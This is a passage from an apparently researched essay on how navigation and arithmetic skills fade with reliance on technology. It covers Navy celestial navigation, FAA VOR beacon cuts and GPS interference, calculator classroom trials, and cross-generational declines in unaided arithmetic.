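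The Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in the summer of 2015, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The Navy also added the subject to its manual of skills required of officers so that the teaching would last. But the new lessons took up only three hours of a broader course, Navigation 310, and covered basic principles and theory. Ocean Navigator pointed out that the syllabus left out the core work of a celestial navigator, and KSL reported that students would not become skilled with a sextant. One instructor called the approach "baby-stepping". These accounts describe the first lessons, and the Academy may have expanded them since.

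The Navy's three classroom hours per student took few resources but achieved little. Bainbridge's doubts about classroom theory apply here, because an officer who has never taken a sight at sea is unlikely to manage one for the first time during a cyberattack. The Navy's working fallback was its trained navigators rather than the midshipmen. The lessons may still have value if they help officers judge a specialist's work or learn the skill faster later.

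### Radio beacons for aircraft

The pilots in the NASA study who got lost without the flight management computer were trying to navigate by VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) beacons. A receiver in the aircraft uses a VOR's signal to work out its direction from the beacon. Pilots can fly from one beacon to the next without satellites, so the FAA wants to keep a reduced network as a backup for GPS.

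The FAA wanted fewer beacons because of their age and cost. More than 95% were past their economic service life, according to the magazine Flying, and replacing them would have cost $1 billion. The FAA published its first plan in 2011. The AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs* reports that the association, which represents private pilots, argued for a larger network, and that planned removals fell from about 500 to 308. The number of airports where a pilot could land without GPS rose from 145 to 189. The FAA adopted its final policy in 2016.

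By 2021 the FAA planned to cut the number of beacons in the mainland United States from 896 to 590, according to its *VOR MON Program Status* (2021). To make up for the removals, it would extend the approved range of the remaining beacons at 5,000 feet above the ground from 40 nautical miles to 70. This would roughly triple the area each beacon covers. A pilot who lost GPS could then navigate between beacons at that height, or find a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles.

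By July 2025 the FAA had removed 200 beacons and planned to remove another 102 and keep 594 (*Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption*, 2025). Nine months later it had removed 215 and decided to end the removal programme early because of funding constraints and other priorities. Deborah Lawrence, who manages the agency's navigation programmes, said in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (2026) that removals paid for by the programme would stop on 9 July 2026 and that the FAA would keep more beacons than it had planned.

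Keeping more beacons may not make the fallback stronger, because the programme also paid for the work that would have filled the gaps between them. Test flights had shown that some beacons did not reach as far as planned, and the FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) attributes the remaining gaps partly to the programme "ending prematurely". It proposes shading the gaps on charts. When the FAA discussed the proposal with industry in April, several participants feared that the shading would confuse pilots, and some preferred to supply the data electronically. The FAA's *Charting Group Minutes* (2026) leave the question open.

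The remaining beacons are also wearing out. Lawrence said most were more than 30 years old and becoming unsustainable. The FAA has no contract to buy replacements and cannot afford to develop a new model, so it is considering options such as stripping some beacons for parts. If the earlier estimate of $1 billion for nearly 1,000 beacons still held, replacing 590 would cost taxpayers and users of the aviation system about $600 million.

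Airliners have a different backup. Distance measuring equipment (DME) on the ground replies to a signal from the aircraft, and the delay gives the distance to the station. The aircraft's computer can calculate its position using the distances to two stations and data from motion sensors on board. The FAA is adding about 123 stations to fill gaps. Before it added stations on the 591-nautical-mile route from central Oregon to Las Vegas, aircraft needed satellite navigation the whole way.

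| Need during a GPS outage | Fallback | Position by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners finding their way | Distances from DME stations | FAA expects to finish high-altitude coverage in 2027 and busy airports in 2035 |
| Aircraft without that equipment | VOR beacons | 215 removed; gaps remain; money for replacements lacking |
| Landing in poor visibility | Instrument landing systems | Kept where commercial aircraft operate; FAA plans to remove some at small airports |

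A working beacon helps only aircraft that can receive its signal. Airlines must carry a navigation system independent of GPS. A private aircraft does not need one if its receiver uses the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which corrects GPS errors and provides vertical guidance for landing. Pilots also need to know how to navigate by beacon. The FAA advises them to practise beacon approaches without loading the procedure into the GPS but, as with its advice on everyday hand flying, leaves it to them whether to do so.

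### Jamming, spoofing and storms

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A *jammer* drowns them in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. A *spoofer* broadcasts imitation signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and may give no warning. Spoofing is harder for a crew to handle because they must notice the error before they can turn to a fallback. False airspeed readings misled nearly all the pilots in the NASA study in a similar way.

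Besides navigating by GPS, aircraft use it to broadcast their position to air traffic control, and in larger aircraft losing it can affect the clocks, satellite communications and the system that warns of high ground. The FAA is therefore keeping radar as well as beacons.

Airlines flying through eastern Europe have encountered such interference, and the FAA expects attacks to become more common in American airspace because they are getting easier to carry out. The argument rests on that expectation and includes no count of incidents. A count would help in deciding how large a network to keep, but it would have to distinguish a few seconds of lost signal from a false position that misled a crew.

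The FAA has published a guide to interference and is working on receivers that can detect spoofing, antennas that resist it, and a way to authenticate civilian GPS signals. ICAO's *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Assembly considered interference with satellite signals under the heading of infractions of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation. This treats jamming as something a state may be responsible for, as well as a hazard for airlines to work around. ICAO cannot stop the jamming itself, so airlines still need the fallback.

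Pilots can lose part of GPS even when nobody attacks it. From 19 to 21 January 2026, disturbances in the upper atmosphere interrupted WAAS precision approaches across the mainland United States and Alaska, and vertical guidance then failed for an extended period over the system's whole coverage area. Lawrence reported that less precise approaches still worked. An airport with an instrument landing system would have had an alternative that did not depend on the satellites.

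### Why sensible choices can remove a fallback

A fallback often costs about the same however many people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people share a backup costing $100,000 a year, so each pays $500. Allowing for how rarely the main system fails, being without the backup would cost 160 of them an average of $600 a year each and the other 40 only $450. The 40 leave to save money. The remaining 160 would then have to pay $625 each, so they leave too. Each person has made a sensible choice, but the group has lost a backup that was worth $114,000 a year to it, more than it cost.

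Skills can disappear in much the same way when people rely on their companions. Suppose hunters travel in random groups of four, and each group needs at least one person who can find the way unaided. If 80% of hunters have the skill, only about one group in 600 lacks it. At 50% it is one group in 16, and at 20% it is two groups in five. While nearly everyone has the skill, a young hunter who doesn't learn it adds very little danger, so the community may not notice the problem until few teachers remain. In reality young hunters often travel together, so the danger would appear sooner in their groups.

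People also see the savings from dropping a fallback immediately, whereas the loss comes years later and may fall on somebody else. The Academy gained teaching time every year after it dropped celestial navigation. An airport that gives up an instrument landing system saves on maintenance from the start, and a pilot who leaves out a VOR receiver saves money at purchase. A jammer affects all the aircraft in an area at once, so pilots without VOR receivers cannot count on one another for help.

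Someone responsible for the whole group can break this pattern. The Navy's senior officer could order the Academy to teach a subject that individual students had little reason to choose, and the FAA can spread the cost of beacons across all users. But an agency with a yearly budget faces the same temptation as a single pilot, as the early end of the beacon programme showed. The United States has countered aviation's dependence on satellites in this way, but only for as long as Congress and the FAA keep paying for a fallback.

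Igloolik had no equivalent authority over wayfinding, and its loss of the skill is the hardest to reverse. The Navy could resume its lessons because navigators had written the method down and some still practised it. Igloolik's elders and the research centre have recorded oral histories since 1986, which can preserve place names and accounts of journeys, but a young hunter would still need to travel with someone who could point out which snowdrifts to steer by.

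## Calculators in lessons: what the experiments found

Schools decide what children practise and when they may use a machine, whereas nobody in Igloolik could decide how young hunters learned to find their way. Schools also let researchers run the kind of experiment that is missing for drivers. Researchers have compared pupils taught with and without calculators in more than a hundred studies.

The main worry about calculators, held by some parents and teachers, was that children who relied on them would never learn basic skills such as addition. According to Ellington (2000), *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, a basic calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974, and within a few years almost every home had one. By 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, between 20% and 50% of American elementary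 school classes used them to some extent.

### How the trials worked

*Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* describes a typical trial. It involved 175 sixth-graders (aged 11 or 12) in six existing classes at two schools. At each school, the researcher randomly assigned two classes to use calculators and one to use only pencil and paper. All six studied the same material on decimals and metric units for 30 to 50 minutes a day over 25 days. The pupils took tests before the lessons, after them, and again later to check what they had retained.

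Researchers who want to combine such trials need a common scale, because one test may have 20 questions and another 100. They use the *effect size*, which is the calculator group's average score minus the other group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread). If the calculator classes average 62 marks, the other classes average 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 2/15, or about 0.13. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 pupils in 100. A negative effect size means the calculator classes did worse. A *meta-analysis* averages the effect sizes from many trials.

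Some trials let pupils use calculators in the final test and others did not. Only the tests without calculators measure unaided skill, so they are the ones that matter for dependence. Almost any pupil does long sums more slowly without a calculator. The trials show whether pupils who used calculators in lessons do these sums worse than they would have after the same weeks with pencil and paper.

### Better on paper, except in Grade 4

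Ray Hembree, a doctoral student at the University of Tennessee, carried out the first large meta-analysis, using 79 research reports on pupils from kindergarten through high school. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published it as an article in 1986. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, found that average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching became better at paper-and-pencil arithmetic and problem solving than pupils without them. The exception was Grade 4 (ages 9 and 10), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills.

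Both effects were small. In tests without calculators, the average effect size for calculation was 0.14, close to the invented example above. In Grade 4 it was −0.15, which would put an average pupil ahead of only about 44 in 100.

American schools expected pupils to master their multiplication tables in about Grade 4, so calculators may have replaced practice just when pupils needed it most. But the Grade 4 figure rests on only seven results and could be a fluke. Hembree's trials mostly covered Grades 3 to 9, and even if calculators made no difference in any of those seven grades, there would be about a 30% chance of a significant effect in at least one.

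### A second round of trials

Ellington repeated the analysis with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, and added one more for an article published in 2003. When pupils could use calculators in the test, calculation and problem solving improved in every grade and at every level of ability. When they could not, calculation improved among weaker pupils in all grades and average pupils in high school. Average pupils up to Grade 8 and strong pupils in all grades calculated no better or worse than those taught without calculators.

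Dessart also supervised Ellington, and she followed Hembree's method, so any flaw in that method would affect both analyses. But hers covered new trials, from years when calculators were cheaper and more familiar. The table gives the average effect sizes from both published articles, with the number of studies in brackets.

| What the researchers measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
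| Calculation, no calculators in the test | 0.14 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation, calculators allowed in the test | 0.64 (29) | 0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (33, leaving out Grades 4 and 7) | 0.22 (12) |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 (56) | 0.20 (12) |

The first row bears most directly on dependence. Its later figure is practically zero, so the more recent trials give no reason to think that calculators improved or harmed pupils' unaided calculation. Ellington's average for a broader measure of number skills, also tested without calculators, was 0.17. The numbers in the second row are larger, probably in good part because the calculator did the sums. The difference between the rows does not measure dependence, because they draw on different sets of trials.

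The meta-analyses differ on weaker pupils. In Hembree's data, these pupils calculated slightly worse in tests without calculators (−0.11), though not significantly. Ellington found that they improved. Earlier, in 1982, Neubauer had concluded from only fourteen documents that calculators did not help below-average pupils to learn and had no place in elementary school. The change since then could mean that teachers had learned to use calculators better, or only that the later trials were different.

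Another update, Smith (1997), combined 24 studies from 1984 to 1995 and found that calculators did not harm paper-and-pencil skills. It adds little to Ellington's review because most of its studies are also in her set, and she points out that it missed several important ones.

### Different advice for younger and older pupils

Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, reviewed the evidence on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14 for two English charities, the Education Endowment Foundation and the Nuffield Foundation. They concluded that calculators do not in general harm pupils' arithmetic, and rated the strength of the evidence as high. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, they advised that primary pupils use calculators "regularly but not every day", and that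 secondary pupils have them more often so that they learn to decide when a calculator is worth using.

The advice on age rests on much less evidence than the general conclusion, which has 133 studies behind it. Besides the Grade 4 result, Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2007 round of TIMSS, a set of mathematics and science tests that many countries give to samples of their pupils. Pupils aged 9 and 10 scored lower in countries that allowed unrestricted use of calculators than in countries that restricted or banned them. Pupils aged 13 and 14 scored higher in countries with unrestricted use than in countries with a ban. The younger group is as old as the American fourth-graders, so two quite different kinds of evidence point to the same age.

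But countries that restrict calculators in primary school may also teach arithmetic differently, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

The Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme, a long-term English study of numeracy from ages 5 to 11, found that pupils did worse both when their teachers rarely allowed calculators and when they allowed them on most days. This suggests that moderate use is best, but some teachers may allow calculators more freely in classes that are already struggling. A school probably loses little by following the advice on age, but no trial has established that three days a week is better than five.

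### Why calculators did so little harm

In the trials that Hembree summarised, teachers used calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", so pupils kept learning to add, multiply and divide by hand. Calculators replaced only part of that practice, since a pupil who checks a written answer on a calculator has still done the sum by hand.

The teacher also decided how often pupils used calculators. Setting aside lessons for written arithmetic fixes the share of work done by hand, which breaks the loop in the small model. The trials therefore could not test whether weak pupils use calculators more when they can choose freely.

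The best evidence on that question comes from the Calculator-Aware Number project, a large English scheme in which primary schools rebuilt their number lessons around calculators. Hodgen and colleagues describe Ruthven's (1998) follow-up of pupils who had used calculators throughout primary school. These pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent at it than a comparison group. They also used calculators less often and worked in their heads more, which is the opposite of what a dependence ratchet would produce.

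The project schools did much more than hand out calculators, though. From an early age their pupils developed their own methods of mental arithmetic, and teachers explicitly taught them to break numbers into convenient parts. To work out 6 × 48, a pupil might do 6 × 50 and take away 12. The schools also expected pupils to decide for themselves when to use the calculator. Pupils in the comparison schools did quick-fire mental sums every day, which taught them to answer fast or give up, and their calculation lessons concentrated on standard written methods. The project pupils may have done better because of the mental arithmetic, with the calculator contributing little. Even so, years of access to a calculator did not stop them from learning to calculate.

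This result complicates Krakauer's advice to learn arithmetic before using a calculator. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws on the history of mathematics teaching to reach a similar view to Krakauer's, arguing that calculators stayed safe because pupils had already built the basic skills and because the machine could do only a limited part of the work. The second reason is easy to accept for a basic calculator, since the pupil still has to decide whether a word problem calls for multiplication or division. This may be why problem solving did not suffer.

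The trials give less support to the first reason. Most of their pupils were at least eight and had already spent years on arithmetic, which fits the argument, but the trials compared lessons with and without calculators and did not test whether the skill has to come first. Pupils in the English project learned the skill and the tool together and did well. The school evidence therefore supports a weaker rule, that pupils should keep practising a skill while they learn to use the tool. Teaching the skill first may matter more for facts that children need to know by heart, such as multiplication tables, which would fit the Grade 4 result.

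Osano concedes that mental arithmetic suffered, but thinks the loss matters little after the early years because older pupils have already built the understanding that mental arithmetic develops. He gives no measurements for this. He also cites Ellington as evidence that the feared collapse in competence did not follow the arrival of calculators. Her meta-analysis compares classes in trials, so it cannot show what happened to a whole country's arithmetic once every child had a calculator at home. Showing that would take decades of national test results.

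### What the critics can say

Many people blamed calculators for poor national results. A contributor to a debate published by the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wrote that, after the country's weak showing in TIMSS, critics mainly blamed calculators, particularly in elementary school, for a general lowering of standards, and some wanted to ban them there. The contributor disagreed, noting that the problems of American schools had many causes. A poor national result cannot show which cause mattered, so it is weak evidence against trials that compared similar classes directly.

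The critics have a better argument, which is that a month-long trial can miss a harm that builds up over years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calculators slowed pupils' progress by 0.02 standard deviations a month. A one-month trial would need about 39,000 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. Over five school years of ten months, the loss would reach a full standard deviation, enough to put an average pupil behind about 84% of pupils who had not used calculators. The average effect in the meta-analyses' short trials could be close to zero despite this harm, even if every trial were perfectly run.

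Researchers could partly answer this by testing pupils again long after the lessons, but few did. Ellington had too little data for a significant result on whether pupils retained their skills, and could not analyse whether they applied them in other subjects. The follow-up of the English project is the main reply to the argument about time, since its pupils had used calculators for years, but it is a single comparison in which the teaching changed as well as the use of calculators.

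Many trials were weak in other ways. In 1976 the educational researcher Marilyn Suydam examined 24 of the earliest trials and found most of them badly designed, often with few pupils and short periods of teaching. Pupils in a class share a teacher, so a trial of whole classes provides less information than the number of pupils suggests. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, 175 pupils in six classes provide about as much information as 34 pupils assigned individually. Some researchers also wrote their own tests, as the researcher in the decimals trial did for one of the two measures. A researcher who hopes that calculators will help may unintentionally write questions that suit the lessons.

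Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which can inflate the average in a meta-analysis. This is less of a concern for Hembree's, because most of its sources were doctoral dissertations, which students have to finish whatever the result.

The studies are also old, and the two main meta-analyses include none from after 2002. In Ellington's article, 22 of the 54 studies involved graphing calculators, which plot equations and are used by older pupils, so her averages are weaker evidence about a nine-year-old doing sums. Hodgen and colleagues also report that her effect sizes varied a good deal for reasons she could not identify, so an average near zero may combine gains in some classes with losses in others.

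The trials provide the weakest evidence on what parents originally feared most. Kindergarten and the first two grades, when children first learn to add and subtract, are badly underrepresented in Hembree's data, and Smith's results for those years were inconclusive. Children who never learned the written methods hardly appear in any of the trials, because participating schools kept teaching those methods. Studying children without this instruction would mean withholding it from some of them for years, and few parents would agree to that.

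## Arithmetic across generations, and the rules on calculators in exams

The classroom trials don't show whether the population as a whole calculates less well than it did before calculators. To find out, researchers have to give people born decades apart similar sums to do without a calculator. Psychologists in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands have done this or something close to it.

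### Canadian students since 1990

Jo-Anne LeFevre, a psychologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, has tested undergraduates since about 1990 on pencil-and-paper arithmetic problems such as 34 + 17 and 127 × 9. The students were aged 18 to 24 and studied a range of subjects. She measures *fluency*, which combines speed and accuracy. In a 2014 technical report, *Putting Two and Two Together*, she and four colleagues described a decline in fluency between 1993 and 2005.

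The size of the decline is harder to pin down. University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students* reports that her students solved an average of 80 problems in the time allowed in 1990 and 60 in 2005, a fall of 25%. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* (2014) puts students educated in the 1990s 20% below those educated in the 1980s. *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) gives a fall of 25 to 40% over twenty years, but later puts fluency in 2010 at about half its level in the early 1990s. The smaller figures roughly agree, but the halving doesn't fit them unless it refers to a narrower set of problems, so the safest estimate is a fall of about a quarter by 2005.

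The students seemed to understand arithmetic but to be slow at it. On a problem like 48 ÷ 6, they recalled the answer only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they subtracted sixes repeatedly, worked from a fact they knew, or guessed. It looks as if they never memorized the tables, although students who had memorized and forgotten them would do the same.

LeFevre and colleagues also found that the decline was correlated with the age at which students said they had first used a calculator. This is weak evidence against calculators because it relies on students' memories, and later students also differed from earlier ones in many other ways. Anything else that changed steadily over those years would show a similar correlation.

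The timing of the decline also fits poorly with calculators as the cause. At Trent University, Brenda Smith-Chant tested first-year psychology students by a similar method. The average score fell from 80 correct answers in 1984 to 73 in 2004 and 56 a few years later. About 70% of the fall came in those last few years, when calculators had already been cheap for roughly three decades. The last group had gone through primary school around the time many Canadian provinces were rewriting their mathematics curricula.

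Undergraduates are also a changing share of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's arithmetic ability stays the same while its universities go from admitting the best 20% at arithmetic to admitting the best 40%. The average student would drop from ahead of 92% of the population to ahead of 83%. Real universities select on many things besides arithmetic, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still look like a decline in arithmetic.

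In Northern Ireland, students' average score on a test of mathematical reasoning, which included calculation, graphs and estimation, fell from 53% in 1992 to 41% in 2002. Psychology students there scored 46% in 2013, so the drop seems to have levelled off, although LeFevre and colleagues report that scores on some of the calculation questions fell markedly over three decades.

### Grandparents against grandchildren

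In *Computational and reasoning abilities in arithmetic*, Geary, Hamson and colleagues (1997) compared generations by testing 372 people in Shanghai and two American cities. The participants were sixth-graders (about 12 years old), twelfth-graders (about 18) and adults aged 60 to 80. The American twelfth-graders were chosen to represent roughly the top 25 to 30% of their age group. The table gives the average number of problems that the two older groups solved correctly in timed tests.

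| Test | Americans aged 60–80 | American twelfth-graders | Chinese aged 60–80 | Chinese twelfth-graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subtraction (9 − 5), 2 minutes | 94.7 | 116.2 | 92.8 | 138.3 |
| Harder subtraction (78 − 9), 2 minutes | 35.4 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 68.1 |
| Adding three numbers (19 + 8 + 27), 4 minutes | 39.0 | 36.0 | 26.9 | 47.2 |

After an adjustment to the older Chinese adults' scores for differences in intelligence and schooling, the two groups of older adults differed significantly only in addition, where the Americans were ahead. The Chinese pupils did better than the American pupils on every test, and the average American sixth-grader was as fast at simple subtraction as a Chinese pupil near the bottom 2% of the class. Geary and colleagues concluded that arithmetic had declined across generations in the United States and improved in China.

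The American decline appears only after the researchers remove the estimated effects of age, intelligence and schooling. In the table's unadjusted scores, the twelfth-graders beat the older adults at simple subtraction and came close to them on the other two tests. Adjusting for age is reasonable, because people slow down as they get older. But the researchers tested everyone only once, so they could not separate the effect of being old from the effect of having been born early. They also seem to have estimated the effect of age from both countries together. If so, a widening gap between the countries would show up as a fall in one and a rise in the other, even if only China had changed.

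*Are East-Asian versus American differences in arithmetical ability a recent phenomenon* (Geary, 1996), an earlier comparison, has a similar limitation. It reported that younger and older American adults were about equally good at arithmetic, although the younger ones did much better on tests of perceptual speed. Their speed should have given them an advantage, which suggests they had learned less arithmetic.

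The stronger evidence of an American decline comes from K. Warner Schaie, whose work Geary and colleagues cite. After adjusting for the slowing that comes with age, Schaie found that people who started school in the 1920s and 1930s calculated better than those who started just after the Second World War, who in turn did better than those who started in the mid-1960s or later. Within families, grandparents also did better than their children, who did better than their own children.

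Calculators cannot explain the first of these drops, because a child who started school in 1945 had left years before pocket calculators existed. Calculators are a doubtful explanation even for pupils who started in the mid-1960s, who had finished most of primary school before calculators became cheap.

The older Americans had lived with cheap calculators for about twenty years by the time of the test, and they still added at least as well as a selected group of teenagers. This suggests that arithmetic learned thoroughly in childhood is fairly durable, though some may have lost speed that nobody measured. Similarly, older drivers' orientation scores held up after years of using GPS.

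### Dutch answers without working

The Dutch evidence is the most detailed because researchers could see how pupils reached their answers. The Netherlands tests samples of pupils at the end of primary school, at about age 12. Hickendorff (2011), in *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school*, re-examined the test booklets of 551 pupils from 1997 and 995 from 2004. The booklets had blank space for working beside every problem, and trained assistants sorted the answers by method. Five multiplication problems appeared in both years, which allows a direct comparison.

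| Five repeated multiplication problems | 1997 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional written method | 65% | 45% |
| Other written methods | 7% | 18% |
| Answer only, no working shown | 17% | 25% |
| Skipped, wrong method or unclear | 10% | 12% |
| Correct answers, averaged over the five problems | 59% | 47% |

The increase in answers without working was mainly among boys, even though the testers in 2004 had reminded pupils that they could use the space. An earlier study by Hickendorff and three colleagues found the same shift in division, from long division to answers without working. Follow-up work indicated that the pupils were calculating in their heads.

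Pupils in the 2011 assessment were less accurate when they worked in their heads. *Solving multiplication and division problems* (Fagginger Auer, 2016) reports that those who used the traditional method got 68% of multiplication problems and 61% of division problems right, while those who wrote nothing down got 51% and 22%.

The change of method explains only part of the decline. Applying the 2011 accuracy rates to the mixtures of methods used in 1997 and 2004 gives a drop of only about 3 points in multiplication, while the actual drop was 12 points. This is a rough estimate, since the 2011 problems were partly different. Hickendorff also found that pupils became less accurate with each method, including the traditional one, which they were using less often.

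From 2004 to 2011 the choice of methods hardly changed and performance stayed at the lower level, so by the definitions used here the decline had stabilised, at least for those seven years. Experts had set a "sufficient" level for multiplication and division that 70 to 75% of pupils were supposed to reach, but in 2004 only 12% did.

Meanwhile Dutch pupils improved at estimating and at number sense, a feel for the size of numbers and how they relate.

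### What else changed

Calculators arrived alongside other changes that could also have lowered scores.

Schools changed what they taught. LeFevre and colleagues describe how Canadian provinces broadened their curricula in the late 1990s, which left less time for practising basic facts. Ontario's 2005 curriculum expected pupils to multiply up to 9 × 9 by the end of Grade 4 "using a variety of mental strategies", but did not require them to memorise the answers. By 2002, publishers in the Netherlands sold only textbooks based on "realistic mathematics", which starts from pupils' own methods and familiar situations. These textbooks no longer included long division.

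Populations also changed, through immigration and wider access to higher education. The published Dutch trend accounts for these changes better than the Canadian figures, because the assessors adjusted it for pupils' social background and the mix of pupils in their schools.

Effort may also have changed. Students who volunteer for a psychologist's arithmetic test gain nothing by hurrying, and a less motivated class solves fewer problems on a timed test even if it is just as skilled. The Dutch pupils worked without time pressure, but the Canadian and American tests rewarded speed.

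If calculators were responsible for the decline in arithmetic, written sums should suffer, while skills that a calculator doesn't replace, such as choosing the right operation, should hold up. The Dutch results fit this pattern, with written multiplication down and estimation up, but the new textbooks also stressed estimation, so the curriculum could explain the pattern too. Geary and colleagues' results fit it less well. After the adjustments, younger Americans scored below older ones on reasoning as well as computation, and one of the reasoning tests asked only which operations a problem required. A calculator does not choose operations for its user, so some broader change in schooling probably played a part.

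Another way is to compare countries with different rules. HealthDay's *Go figure* reports a study at the University of Saskatchewan in which students who had gone to school in China, where children rarely used calculators, did mental arithmetic faster than students educated in Canada, though both groups got the answers right. Chinese and Canadian schools differ in many other ways, including how much arithmetic pupils practise, so the study shows that the Canadian students' slower speed was avoidable, but not that calculators caused it.

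Calculators may still have had an influence that these comparisons miss, because they could have changed the curriculum. Fagginger Auer traces the Dutch reforms to a 1959 conference at Royaumont in France, where reformers proposed giving less weight to written methods in view of the rise of computers and calculators. On that account, pupils who never used a calculator could still have learned less long division because schools had already adjusted their teaching to the machines, much as organisations can stop investing in a skill because they expect to automate it.

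### What adult surveys can tell

The largest international source on how adults calculate years after leaving school is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs among people aged 16 to 65. The OECD published results from the second round, which covered 31 countries and economies, in December 2024. Over about a decade, numeracy had risen in some countries, including Finland and Singapore, and fallen in others. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest levels of numeracy grew from 29% in 2017 to 34% in 2023.

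People taking this test may use a calculator, so it measures whether they know what to do with the numbers in a bill or a chart, and barely measures unaided skill. A country's score could rise while its people became steadily worse at sums on paper. The fall in American scores is worrying because it means that more adults struggle even with a calculator.

The OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, known as PISA, have the same limitation. Canada once ranked fifth of 30 countries in PISA mathematics while its universities were complaining about students who could not add. Smith-Chant and Sherry Mantyka, who directs a mathematics learning centre at Memorial University in Newfoundland, told University Affairs that PISA tests how people apply mathematics and that its scores do not correlate with the basic fluency of students entering university.

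Canada's PISA scores have since fallen too. The C.D. Howe Institute's *The Path from the Canada Investment Summit to a More Prosperous Canada* reports that every province lost more than 20 points after 2003, roughly a year of schooling, and that the decline began well before the pandemic. In the latest analysis for the same think tank, Tramonte and Emery (2026) estimate that by 2025 the median student had fallen behind by 2.1 to 4.8 years of learning, with the smallest loss in Quebec and the largest in New Brunswick. The arrival of calculators is a poor explanation for these losses, which came long after calculators were universal and on a test that allows them. Weak arithmetic could still have contributed, because a pupil who has to work out 7 × 8 in the middle of an algebra problem has less attention left for the algebra.

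### Exams without calculators, and with them

An exam that bans calculators gives teachers a reason to keep teaching written and mental methods. It works like the compulsory share of hand work in the small model, but only while pupils still have another such exam to take.

In 2014 England stopped allowing calculators in the standard mathematics tests for 11-year-olds, which until then had permitted them in one of the two written papers. Elizabeth Truss, then an education minister, announced the change in November 2012, arguing that children should be confident with basic methods before they used a calculator. Since 2022 schools have also had to give pupils aged 8 and 9 an online times tables check, with six seconds for each answer.

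Calculator rules loosen as pupils get older. At 16, one of the three papers in England's main mathematics exam bans calculators. At 18, in the advanced course, pupils may use them throughout. This order fits the hint of harm at ages 9 and 10 in the classroom trials. It fits less well with Hodgen and colleagues' advice on primary schools. A teacher preparing a class for a calculator-free test has less reason to follow that advice.

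In the United States, by contrast, calculator rules for older pupils have loosened. From 2016, the SAT, a test that many applicants take for university entrance, had a 25-minute section without calculators. When the College Board, which runs the test, moved it onto computers, it merged the two mathematics sections and allowed calculators throughout, reasoning that this reflects how students use them in and out of school. Students abroad began taking the new version, which has a built-in graphing calculator, in 2023, and those in the United States in March 2024. In 2025 the College Board barred handheld calculators that can rearrange algebraic expressions. Its Advanced Placement calculus exam, for pupils studying at university level, still has a part without calculators.

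Canada has at times allowed calculators at a much younger age. A commentary carried by CBS News said pupils could use a calculator at all times during Ontario's Grade 6 test, which they take at about age 11. England now forbids calculators at that age.

Governments seldom change one thing at a time, so it is hard to establish whether a calculator ban works. England's 9- and 10-year-olds averaged 542 points in mathematics in the 2011 round of TIMSS and 552 in 2023, on a test that does not allow calculators at that age. That is a small gain on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100. England introduced a new primary curriculum in 2014, the same year as its calculator ban, and added the times tables check later. The scores show that a country can raise unaided arithmetic slightly in an age of calculators, but not which of the three measures caused the gain.

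Some Canadians want a times tables check like England's. Stokke (2026) proposes a compulsory one by the end of Grade 4 and expects it to cost little and help a great deal. Unlike Canada's PISA results, it would measure unaided skill the same way each year.

### Ratchet, lower level or choice?

Unaided arithmetic has probably declined in several countries. The evidence is best for Dutch 12-year-olds and Canadian undergraduates, and in both cases it suggests that they didn't learn the skills in the first place, rather than learning and then losing them.

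There is much less evidence that the loss reinforces itself. LeFevre and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which weak arithmetic makes people anxious, anxiety takes up attention, and they then learn less. The cycle is plausible, but nobody in these studies measured whether people with weaker arithmetic went on to use a calculator more. The Dutch results show a similar pattern in division, where weaker pupils were less likely to write out their working, although their choice of method affected their accuracy more than it did for stronger pupils. This was a poor choice of method, but it did not push national performance down further after 2004.

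The loss also seems to be reversible at school age. When researchers made pupils who preferred mental division write out their working, their chance of a correct answer rose by 16 percentage points on average. Leiden University's *Improving maths in sixth graders* (2016) reports that weaker pupils did better when they had to write their calculations down, and that after training they were more likely to do so unprompted. Long division has also returned, and according to *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*, current Dutch textbooks teach it in sixth grade, after the newer method.

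Schools in the Netherlands and Canada decided to spend less time on written arithmetic, partly because machines could do it, and pupils' written arithmetic declined. England decided to keep the skill in primary school and let it go in stages afterwards. Committees and ministers made these decisions, rather than society as a whole, and many parents and mathematicians objected. Some of the decisions were later changed, so this history is better described as a series of choices than as a dependence ratchet, which should be harder to reverse.

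No exam makes adults practise arithmetic. Many probably let the skill fade and lose little by it, since almost every phone includes a calculator. The loss harms people who need arithmetic for something else. At Memorial University about 500 first-year students a year needed remedial mathematics, and Smith-Chant has seen many psychology students give up psychology rather than take the compulsory statistics course.

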